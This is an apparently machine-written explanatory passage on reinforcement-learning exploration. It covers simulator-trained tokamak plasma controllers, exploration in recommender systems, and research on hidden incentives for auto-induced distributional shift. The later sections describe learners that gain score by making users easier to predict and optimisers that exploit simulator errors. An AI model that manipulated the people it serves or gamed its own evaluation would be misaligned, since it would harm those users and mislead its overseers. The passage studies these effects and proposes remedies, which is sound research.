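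People and helpers together still controlled 56% of the robot's training steps. The helpers also need prior knowledge of the task. The robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks where the group left out the written program.

During the ring task's 131 minutes of training, a person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds, not counting time spent watching. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety override, and people used it mostly early in training, when the robot might enter unsafe states, so someone had to be ready to step in. The Atari formula includes every observation the overseer has to look at, and by that measure the saving in human time may be much smaller.

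## Fusion plasma: exploring in a simulator before touching the machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have broken away from their atoms. Researchers build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion as a source of electricity. The plasma can hit the wall a few thousandths of a second after control fails, too soon for an operator to prevent damage as they could with a slow robot arm.

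In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network did all its exploring in a simulator and then controlled the real plasma without further learning.

### Three milliseconds

Physicists often stretch a plasma vertically because this helps it keep its heat. But a stretched plasma is unstable. If it drifts up or down, the magnetic field pushes it further in the same direction. In the most stretched shape that Degrave and colleagues tested, a drift would grow at a rate of about 1,400 per second without control. If the rate stayed constant, a drift of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in ln(100)/1,400 seconds, or 3.3 milliseconds. TCV's controller can adjust the coils only 33 times in that period.

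A disruption is the sudden loss of a plasma. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges (runs of the machine) on a Chinese tokamak ended in disruptions, and that vertical drift caused 77% of them. An uncontrolled drift can put severe electromagnetic forces on the vessel. JET, a large European tokamak, cut its disruption rate from about 15% to below 4% over a decade. All these plasmas had working controllers, whereas a program that started by choosing coil voltages at random would presumably lose the plasma almost every time.

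It would also need far more discharges than any laboratory could provide. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained one TCV controller for about 40 hours on 1,000 copies of the simulator. Each copy took about five hours to simulate one second of plasma, so the controller gained roughly as much experience as 8,000 one-second discharges would provide.

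### The simulator and the reward

The simulator, FGE, calculates the electric currents in the coils, the vessel wall and the plasma. It then finds the plasma shape in which the magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure. FGE describes the pressure and current in the plasma with simple curves that have a few adjustable parameters, rather than modelling how heat and current spread. Even with this simplification, it runs nearly 20,000 times slower than real time.

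Ten thousand times a second, the policy receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the current targets, and sets the voltages of 19 coils. None of the measurements shows the plasma's shape directly, so the policy has to learn to infer it from them.

The reward measures how closely the simulated plasma matches its targets, such as total current and 32 points on its boundary. It converts each error to a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores, giving more weight to the worst ones. With a typical weighting, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to about 0.33, even though their average is 0.6. The agent therefore gains little from improving one quantity while another stays far off target. The simulation stops with a large penalty if the agent exceeds an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil.

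Training uses a policy network, which chooses the voltages, and a "critic" network, which estimates how much reward will follow. The policy network has to be small because it has only 50 microseconds per decision on TCV's computer. The critic never runs on the machine, so it can be larger and can retain information from earlier measurements. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, and training generally took one to three days.

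During training, the policy explores by choosing each voltage at random around its preferred value. On TCV it always uses the preferred value, so it doesn't explore there. A conventional controller creates the plasma and hands control to the policy at a set time.

### The shapes it held on TCV

For a basic test, Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the boundary within 2 centimetres. The table gives the errors measured on the real machine as root-mean-squares, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

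| Plasma | Current error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test of moving and reshaping the plasma | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Stretched to 1.9 times its width | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a D shape facing the other way) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The boundary errors are approximate, because researchers calculate the boundary from magnetic measurements, typically to within about 1 centimetre. In the snowflake configuration, the controller also had to move two X-points, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, from 34 centimetres apart to 6.6, and it placed them with an error of 3.7 centimetres.

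In another test, the controller held two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds while raising the current in both. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of engineering work. Their method required changing only the simulated starting state and the reward.

### Varying what nobody can measure

A policy that works in FGE may fail on TCV because the simulator doesn't match the real machine exactly, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. The group reduced this gap by adding the measured delays and noise of TCV's sensors and power supplies to the simulator. But some properties of the plasma vary between discharges, and the controller can't measure them directly. These include its electrical resistance, its pressure and how strongly its current is concentrated at the centre. The simulator drew new values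 for them at the start of every run, from ranges based on past experiments. The agent didn't receive these values, so it had to learn a policy that worked across the ranges. Researchers call this technique parameter randomisation, or domain randomisation.

Suppose a plasma is off centre by x, and the controller applies a correction of k × x, which moves the plasma back by g × k × x. The engineers' best estimate of g is 1. A program trained only with g = 1 will choose k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. But if g is really 2.2, an error of 1 centimetre becomes −1.2 centimetres, then 1.44, and keeps growing.

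If g could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5, the choice with the best worst case is k = 2/3. With g = 2.2, each step now shrinks the error to 47% of its previous size. The drawback is that when g is 1, a third of the error remains after each step. Randomisation protects the controller only against variations that engineers thought to include. If g is 3.2, which is outside the range, the error grows by 13% per step.

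FGE is also known to predict poorly in some conditions. The group ended the simulation or reduced the reward when the agent entered these conditions, a method they call "learned-region avoidance". They also used it to avoid a hardware fault. When the current in a TCV coil changes direction, the power supply can stick at zero if the controller requests too little voltage. The group penalised currents near zero, which taught the policy to cross zero with a higher voltage.

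### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a program can lose by planning in a wrong model. Each run has H steps, every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model gets the rewards right. In every situation, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability. Then, for any policy,

|expected reward in the model − expected reward in reality| ≤ ε × H(H − 1)/2.

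In the proof, the model and the real system run side by side, paired so that at each step they move to different states with probability at most ε. If this first happens at step t, each of the H − t remaining rewards can differ by at most 1. Summing ε × (H − t) over all steps gives the formula.

The program picks the policy that does best in the model. The model may overrate this policy and underrate the one that is really best, so the loss can be up to twice as large, or ε × H(H − 1). With ε = 0.001, the lemma gives:

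| Steps | Highest possible reward | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 (0.9%) |
| 100 | 100 | 9.9 (9.9%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 (99.9%) |

With ten times as many steps, the loss can be about a hundred times as large. A one-second discharge on TCV has 10,000 steps, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% would require an ε of about one in a million.

FGE can't be that accurate, since it leaves out much of what happens inside a plasma, yet its controllers worked on TCV. One reason is that the lemma assumes the worst after any difference between model and reality, while a controller with sensors can correct many errors. For example, if a model error pushes the plasma 0.1 millimetres off course at every step, the plasma will be 10 centimetres off after 1,000 steps without correction. But if the controller removes a tenth of the displacement at each step, the plasma never gets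 more than 1 millimetre off course.

The lemma also uses the largest error anywhere in the model, but a policy's gap depends only on errors in the situations it reaches. A policy that avoids situations that FGE models poorly therefore has a smaller gap. However, the policy can't use sensor readings to recover a plasma that has already hit the wall.

### Why an optimiser finds the simulator's mistakes

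A training program keeps the policies that score well in the simulator, including those that score well only because the simulator is wrong. This makes simulator errors matter more than they would if they were as likely to lower a policy's score as to raise it.

Suppose 100 policies would all score 80 on the real machine, and the simulator's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will be about 92.5 on average, but the policy that earned it will still score 80 on the machine. With 10,000 such policies, the best simulated score rises to about 99, so comparing more policies makes the forecast more misleading without improving the policy chosen. The effect is usually smaller in practice because policies that resemble each other have similar errors.

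Tracey and colleagues had this worry about a method they used to speed up training. Their agent quickly learned to hold a rounded plasma but took days to discover how to create an active X-point, which it could attempt only after controlling the whole first part of the discharge. The agent with the twenty switches faced much the same difficulty. Tracey's team divided the discharge into three parts and started some simulators at the beginning of each, which cut the training time from about 40 hours to 10.

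However, the coil currents now reset at the start of each part, so the agent might have learned to raise them recklessly. To prevent this, some simulators always ran the full discharge. The group saw no sign of the problem in simulation or in a test on TCV.

The researchers also tried to make the controller more accurate by using a stricter reward. Under the original reward, a controller earned the full score if the boundary error was at most half a centimetre. Under the stricter one, it earned the full score only if there was no error. They tested the controllers on a plasma that had to keep the same shape for one second.

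| Controller | Boundary error in simulation | Boundary error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Improved training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Improved training and stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. The extra training may have fitted the policy to details of FGE that don't hold for TCV. But each policy's result on the machine comes from a single discharge, and Tracey and colleagues suggest another possible reason. The plasma's resistance in that discharge was near the edge of the range used in training, and the stricter policy may have performed less well under those conditions.

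A snowflake test had similarly mixed results. In simulation, a reward that stressed the X-points reduced the error in their position from 3.46 centimetres to 0.27. On TCV, the error measured before control failed fell from 3.66 centimetres to 1.74, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. Tracey and colleagues concluded that higher accuracy in simulation would bring little further gain unless the gap between the simulator and the machine got smaller.

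### Later tests on real machines

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They used a simulator that also models how heat and particles move through the plasma. Training took less than a day on a small computer cluster.

They introduced the controller gradually. It could take over in the last part of a discharge, after other scientists had finished their experiments. In its first test it controlled the plasma for half a second, with the machine's separate vertical stabiliser still running. In the next it had control for three seconds, and the operators switched off the stabiliser partway through without any loss of quality.

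The first controllers had trained on plasmas that cooled during every simulated run, so most of their experience was at low pressure. On DIII-D, their errors in shape and position grew as heating raised the pressure. In one discharge, the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall than planned.

For the next controllers, the group kept the temperature and density fixed within each run but varied them widely between runs. Changes in heating then had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre. One of these controllers had an average boundary error mostly below 1.2 centimetres over 11 discharges, but its vertical error at the X-point was still about 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training. They considered the difference between simulation and experiment the main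 limit on precision.

Xing and colleagues trained a controller for the plasma's vertical position alone, for the Chinese machine EXL-50U. Their simulator used data from one real discharge and updated its equations every 10 milliseconds to follow the changing plasma. To make the simulation match two recorded discharges, they had to multiply the position reading by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other, and add noise. Without this correction, the simulated plasma in the second case tended to go out of control, although the real one had not.

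The controller then kept the real plasma stable in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. It was about as accurate as the machine's usual controller but used less voltage. It ran for only a set period of each discharge, 200 milliseconds in one example, and the usual controller ran the rest.

### Whole scenarios and changed physics, in simulation only

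All these controllers take over a plasma that already exists. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one to carry out most of the start-up phase on EAST, another Chinese tokamak. The plasma begins small and touching the inner wall. The controller has to raise its current and density, enlarge it, and then detach it from the wall by forming two X-points. An agent can earn a decent reward by keeping the plasma against the wall and never trying to detach it. The group therefore added a bonus for every step after a successful detachment.

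Adishchev and colleagues tested the controller in 1,024 simulated start-ups with different targets. It detached the plasma in 86% of them, and the plasma was still detached at the end in 58%. Among start-ups with target currents above 300 kA, only 28% ended with the plasma still detached. They suspect that many of these targets are impossible without extra heating. They say that the controller isn't accurate enough to run a real machine. It is meant to help physicists find out which start-ups are worth trying, and a failed attempt in the simulator uses only computing time.

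In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) tested a control policy in a simulator whose physics they changed after training. The simulated plasma was the size of one in ITER, the international reactor being built in France. The policy controlled the heat energy stored in the plasma and a measure of how its magnetic field lines twist. They trained the policy with one model of how heat escapes from a plasma, then tested it with each of two others. They also changed the plasma's density and how much of the heating it absorbed.

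The combined error was 3.2% with the original heat-loss model, and 5.3% and 4.3% with the replacements. The targets differed between tests, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Swapping the model is a harder test than varying a few numbers in the same equations, but all the heat-loss models came from existing physics, and the rest of the simulator stayed the same.

They also gave the policy false readings, which it had no way to detect. When the reported energy was 50 megajoules too high, the policy reduced the heating until the reading was close to its target of 270 megajoules again. The real energy in the simulated plasma was then about 223 megajoules, 17% below the target.

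### Simulators learned from past discharges

Physics simulators don't reliably predict how temperature and rotation vary between the centre and the edge of a plasma. An alternative is to learn a simulator, often called a world model, from data. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a model learned from earlier discharges to help avoid tearing instability on DIII-D.

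In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 25 neural networks on about 16,000 DIII-D discharges from more than a decade. Each simulated run uses one network chosen at random, so the policy has to work with all 25. This resembles parameter randomisation, but the variation comes from differences between the networks' predictions instead of ranges chosen by engineers.

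The data also created a sim-to-real gap, because the networks learned from smooth measurements calculated after each discharge, while a controller receives noisier ones during it. The group trained another network to convert the smooth measurements into realistic live ones. In simulated tests with live-style readings, the total penalty for errors in rotation was 405 for a policy trained with this conversion and 1,032 for one trained without it.

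Sonker and colleagues then tried their controllers in two real discharges. The error in rotation speed was 27 kilometres per second, against an average target of 139. The error in electron temperature was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, about half the average target of 1.4. The temperature was already rising sharply when the controller took over. The researchers present these discharges as demonstrations because two are too few for statistical conclusions.

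A learned simulator lets an agent explore quantities that physics simulators handle badly, but that doesn't mean the agent can safely explore conditions unlike those in the records. The model is least reliable where data is scarce, which includes conditions that operators have never tried or have avoided because they are dangerous.

The simulation lemma shows how much rare situations can matter. Suppose a model has an error of 0.0001 per step in familiar situations and 0.05 in rare ones. If a policy spends only 1% of its time in rare situations, they account for about five sixths of the model's average error. And if the model's errors make some of these situations look better than they are, training will favour policies that spend more time there.

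Disagreement between the networks can give some warning that their predictions are wrong. Sonker and colleagues expose the policy to this disagreement during training, although they don't penalise it separately. But networks trained on the same records can make the same mistakes, as those of the cooling controller BCOOLER did.

A physics simulator has an advantage over recorded data in new conditions, because its equations may still hold where there are no data. Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's past experiments to improve their policy, but they doubted that the records were varied enough, and they had little or no data for new plasma shapes. A network would have learned little about holding two droplets from records of single plasmas, whereas FGE's equations covered both cases.

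Evidence from tokamaks so far suggests that learned simulators do more to expand which quantities an agent can explore than the range of conditions in which it can explore them. Widening that range requires collecting data just beyond familiar conditions, with a fallback policy ready, and retraining the model before going further. ActSafe widens its range in a similar way. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) combined a learned model with real experiments for shutting a plasma down in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*. However, tokamaks supply such data slowly, and Sonker and colleagues describe access to DIII-D as competitive and rare.

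### What a simulator can't contain

A simulator is useful for exploration because it can reveal consequences of its equations or data that nobody had noticed, but it can't reveal a physical effect that both leave out. If an instability is missing from the simulator, running more simulated discharges won't produce it. Randomising the plasma's resistance or pressure doesn't help, because that only changes the numbers in the same equations.

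Sensors and actuators often fail in real experiments, but Sonker and colleagues had not yet included such failures in training. Degrave and colleagues could train their policy to avoid stuck power supplies only because they already knew about the fault. They also warn that controllers that learned to avoid disruptions in simulation are not guaranteed to avoid them on a real machine. If a tokamak can't tolerate a certain kind of disruption, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system.

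People are harder to simulate than plasmas. A plasma obeys the same physical laws whatever a controller did the day before, but people remember what happened, change their habits and may learn to work around a program. Records show how they reacted to the old policy, and a new policy may cause reactions nobody has seen. Simulated users can help train a coding agent, but they have the same limitation. If a program decides what people see every day, its effects on them may take months to appear, and a simulator can include those effects only if its designers already know how people will change.

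## Recommendation systems: limiting how exploration changes people and data

Engineers can train a tokamak controller in a simulator, but a video platform has to explore on its own users. A single bad trial does little harm, since the viewer gets a dull video and moves on. The later effects matter more, because the trials determine which videos the system can recommend in future, and watching a video may change what people want to watch next.

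A recommendation system predicts how each user will respond to each item and shows the items with the best predictions. A new item has no viewing records, so the system tends to rank it low and, like the greedy mopping robot, may never get the data to correct its estimate. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. To address it, many platforms reserve a small share of impressions (single showings of an item to a user) for new items.

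### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which a random half of the users get the new version and the other half keep the old one. This works badly for exploration because the videos that the exploring half discover go into a shared collection, which benefits both halves. Suppose untested videos reduce the exploring half's viewing time by 1%, and the good videos they discover increase everyone's by 3%. Viewing time then rises 2% in the exploring half and 3% in the other, so exploration appears to reduce viewing time by about 1%.

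In 2023, a group at Google addressed this by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users and 5% of videos might go to the version with exploration, and another 5% of each to the version without it. Each group of users sees only its own videos, so a discovery in one group can't help the other. The researchers found that exploration increased the number of videos the system could later recommend, and they linked having more such videos to a better long-term experience for users.

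The split itself also reduces viewing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Price of Isolation* by giving every group on a large short-video platform the same recommendation policy. With 10% of viewers in a group, cutting the share of creators they could see from 70% to 10% reduced the time they spent watching exploratory videos by 12.3% and the number of stories they finished by 19%. A smaller group, with 2% of viewers and creators, lost 29.8% of its exploratory viewing time. Losses over the whole feed were about ten times smaller, but experiments on exploration are meant to measure exploratory viewing, where the losses were as large as many of the effects researchers look for.

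Part of the reason is that the best of a few candidates is usually worse than the best of many. One might expect this to stop mattering on a huge platform, where even a small fraction of the videos is a vast number. Shen and colleagues show that it depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, keeping a fraction p of n candidates lowers the expected quality of the best one by about

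ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.58).

With p = 0.1, the loss is 24% for 10,000 candidates and 16% for a million. If exceptional matches follow a power law with exponent α, the loss is about 1 − p^(1/α), which doesn't depend on n. With α = 10 and p = 0.1, it is 21%.

Pinterest rejected this kind of split. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing every collection of images, videos and products would cost too much. An experiment on a fraction of the content also can't measure how users respond to all of it. Such an experiment makes the site worse for the users involved, which limits how many the company can run at once.

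Pinterest instead restricts one group of users to content that existed before the experiment began. It removes an equal amount of content at random for the comparison group, so both groups have the same amount to choose from. The difference in successful sessions between the groups measures the value of the new content. This difference was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. However, it reflects the value of having any new content, some of which would have found an audience without deliberate exploration.

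### How much exploration people tolerate

In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. The service showed each person a panel of five recommendations. Between zero and five of them were picked at random, depending on the group.

According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, including one or two random films in a recommendation panel had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found it. With more random films, people rated the panel significantly worse and interacted with it much less. Too much exploration therefore defeats its purpose, because people who ignore the recommendations provide little data about them.

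Two films out of five is 40%, but each person only had to choose one film, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep using a service that gave them 40% random items every day. Platforms explore much less than this. In an experiment described in *PIE* (2023), Facebook Watch held exploratory videos to roughly 6% of impressions.

### Spending a fixed budget

A system that caps total exploration must still decide how to divide it among new items. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Google with a fixed total budget and a minimum and maximum for each item in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. A model predicts how likely an item is to become "discoverable", meaning the main system will later recommend it at least a set number of times.

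Suppose the maximum is 1,000 impressions and the target probability is 90%. A video predicted to reach 90% after 300 impressions gets 300. One predicted to reach only 60% after 1,000 gets the full 1,000, because the extra exposure may be enough for it to succeed. One predicted to reach only 5% gets an amount that depends on viewers' reactions so far. The system still shows it to some viewers because the prediction may be wrong.

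*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), by largely the same group, adds a rule about who should see a new video. The system withholds the video from a user whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated average satisfaction rate. Suppose 6 of the first 10 viewers were satisfied. If the system initially considers all rates equally likely, its estimate is 58%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a user with a predicted chance of 45% still gets the video. Once 60 of 100 viewers have been satisfied, the estimate is 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the cut-off is 50% and the system withholds the video from that user.

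In a live test, this rule reduced exploratory impressions by 20% and increased the number of recommendable videos by 10%. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, showing more exploratory items brought no significant gain and a negative trend in engagement, while selecting them better significantly increased discovery.

Thompson sampling needs a different limit, on how often new items outrank established ones. Suppose a game's best thumbnail image gets 5% of viewers to play. If the system treats all rates as equally likely for a new image, its random draw will exceed 5% about 95% of the time, so the new image will get most of the traffic until the system next updates its estimates. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) adjusts the initial estimate so that a new item has a chosen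 probability, such as 10%, of outranking the current best. In a test on thumbnails at the game platform Roblox, this increased the rate at which people went on to play and reduced wasted impressions.

Pinterest adds a bonus to new items that shrinks as they gain exposure:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions).

With β = 0.03, the bonus falls to half its initial size after 100 impressions and to a tenth after 3,300. In search, where an irrelevant result is more annoying, an item must also reach a minimum relevance to get any bonus. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that they strictly limited how much each change they launched could reduce overall engagement.

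A single exploration budget may suit some users badly. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) used records of film ratings and music listening to look for the point at which more exploration stops helping a user. Users with short histories reached it sooner. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) found a similar pattern with simulated users. Given lists of five items, they preferred the exploratory list 72.7% of the time when they had 50 items in their history, but only 48.3% when they had 10. If this is right, users with short histories are the least willing to accept exploration, even though the system most needs to learn about them.

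Neither study tested real people's reactions. Ayiku and colleagues counted a recommendation as successful if it matched what the person chose next in the old records. This puts exploration at a disadvantage, because someone who never saw an unfamiliar film had little chance to choose it.

### A campaign that taught the recommender

Exploration can also affect users directly. Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) argue in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* that it improves people's experience as well as the system's data. They single out serendipity, or pleasant surprise, which they say changes users' states and improves their long-term experience. A system with this influence can also change users in ways that don't benefit them.

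*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to discourage late-night viewing. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, those users watched 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

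They propose accidental exploration as the explanation. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and rarely showed them such videos, so it got few responses that could correct the estimate. The reminders provided those responses, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. The increase in viewing is well established because the platform assigned users at random. The explanation is less certain, although it fits the logs of what users saw before and after the campaign.

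If the explanation is correct, the campaign revealed a taste that people already had. A recommender may also create new tastes, or drive away the people it can't satisfy.

### Two ways to become more accurate

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for this kind of effect, in which a learner's own behaviour changes its inputs. For example, if a news site's recommendations drive moderate readers away, the recommender has caused the site's later data to come from a different group of people. If a crash-prediction program trained in summer is used in winter, its inputs also change, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the program didn't cause the snow.

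A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose a site has equal numbers of two types of user. It correctly predicts 90% of clicks by the first type and 60% by the second, so its accuracy is 75%. If it learns to predict 70% of the second type's clicks, its accuracy rises to 80%. If it instead drives away half of the second type, its accuracy also rises to 80%, or (2 × 90% + 60%) / 3, so an evaluator who sees only the accuracy can't tell which happened.

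A recommender can change who its users are by driving some away, and it can change what the remaining users like, such as by showing them one topic until they become interested in it. Krueger and colleagues object when a system gains from a shift that its designers never wanted it to cause, but they do not consider shifts bad in themselves. A program that warns drivers of collisions, for example, changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

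The researchers say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score, and hidden if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it. Most recommenders have some incentive to make users more predictable. They designed two small tests to find out which learning methods keep this incentive hidden.

### A wrong guess that pays off later

In the first test, a program must predict two random numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly 0 on the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

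Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always guesses 0 has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it instead always guesses just over 0.5 for one of them, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the other falls to 0. The worse guess therefore lowers its total error from 2 to about 1.25.

Ordinary training doesn't find this trick. After each step, it moves the guesses towards 0, because that would have reduced the error on that step. The trick's benefit appears only on the next step, and the calculation doesn't include the earlier guess's role in causing it.

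Population-based training can find it. This method trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares their recent scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. If one learner happens to guess above 0.5, its task becomes easier and its score improves. The outer loop then copies that learner without information about why it scored well.

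### An agent meant to ignore the future

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

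Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so defecting is the desired behaviour in this test and an agent that mostly cooperates fails. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to change its users today to benefit from them tomorrow.

Agents trained without an outer loop almost always passed both tests, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often failed. Across populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, failures were more common in larger populations and with more frequent comparisons. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and more frequent comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

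Agents could fail even when the outer loop compared them after every step. The proposed explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. Each comparison covers only one step, but the reward at that step already reflects the previous one.

Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. The agent chose at random on 10% of steps and estimated the value of each action from its average reward. When it defected for a while, most of its defections followed other defections and earned −0.5, so cooperating began to look as good. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed close and the agent cooperated most of the time, in several runs on 80 to 90% of steps. These failures required starting with the previous action set to "cooperate" and one artificial memory of a bad defection.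 Without this start, the agent always learned to defect.

### Swapping the environments

The group's remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If learner A sacrifices some of its score to make the next step easier, learner B gets the benefit. Because this lowers A's score and raises B's, it does not make the outer loop more likely to copy A.

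In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. It also eliminated the failures of Q-learning. The main exception was a population of 10 learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender put an article at the top for one type of user, those users became more interested in its topic. They also visited more often if they already liked the topic and less often if they disliked it. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

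Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. Once accuracy was above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

Here, context swapping had no noticeable effect on how much the users changed under population-based training, and it made learning worse under ordinary training. The copies all started with the same users but soon diverged. A learner that moved to another copy then met a population with different interests, so what it had learned no longer applied. On a real platform the problem would be worse, because nobody can make identical copies of the users.

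The simulation shows that a change in the training method can increase a recommender's influence on people even though the designers still reward only accuracy. It can't show how strong this influence is in real recommenders, because the group built it into the simulation's rules. Companies often have an outer loop without calling it one. If a platform tests many versions of its recommender for a month each and keeps those with the most viewing, it may select a version that makes users easier to please, even if every version was trained to predict only the next click.

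### When retraining settles down

Performative prediction is the general term for prediction that affects what it predicts. A company trains a model on its current data and deploys it, which changes people's behaviour. It then retrains the model on the new data and repeats this. The process is stable if it reaches a model that best fits the data that result from its own deployment.

A theorem from 2020 gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches such a point:

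ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss function, which measures the model's error, must curve upwards in every direction, and γ is its smallest curvature. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

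Suppose a model predicts how many minutes people will spend on sports videos, and the site features sports more prominently when the prediction is higher. People watch for 10 minutes plus ε times the prediction. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If ε = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20. If ε = 1.2, they are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. In reality, they would stop at some limit that the formula leaves out, such as the length of the day.

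At 20 minutes the model's predictions are correct, but its own recommendations cause half of the viewing. The company therefore can't tell from accurate predictions how much it is influencing people. To estimate ε, it could explore a little by giving sports a randomly chosen place for some users and comparing how much they watch, much as the cooling controller varied its fans at random.

### Four kinds of limit

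A cap on exploratory traffic limits how many untested items people see, but the other recommendations can also shift people's interests. If 6% of impressions are exploratory, the recommender chooses the other 94% because it predicts that people will respond to them. A cap also doesn't control how the system uses what it learns. The sleep reminders appeared for only four hours a night during one week, but they affected people's feeds for longer.

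Engineers can hide the incentive, by training the system to ignore the future or by swapping contexts, without having to list every way of manipulating people. But the tests show that the incentive can reappear when engineers change the training method. Hiding it also doesn't prevent accidental influence. In the simulated news site, users changed under ordinary training too.

Another proposal is to penalise shifts in people's interests. The designers train a model to predict how people's interests develop, then subtract a penalty for the difference between the predictions with the recommender and under some baseline. Suppose policy A produces 30 points of engagement and shifts interests by 0.4, while policy B produces 26 and shifts them by 0.1. With a penalty of 20 per unit of shift, A scores 30 − 8 = 22 and B scores 26 − 2 = 24, so the system chooses B. This penalty applies to the policy's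 effect on people, unlike a trust region, such as the one in CPO, which limits how much an update can change the policy itself.

The penalty depends on an accurate model of people, and errors in that model could favour a policy whose influence it fails to detect. The baseline also matters, because a baseline of no change gives the system an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues warn against this, since people may change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument. They generally prefer a system with no incentive to influence preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them.

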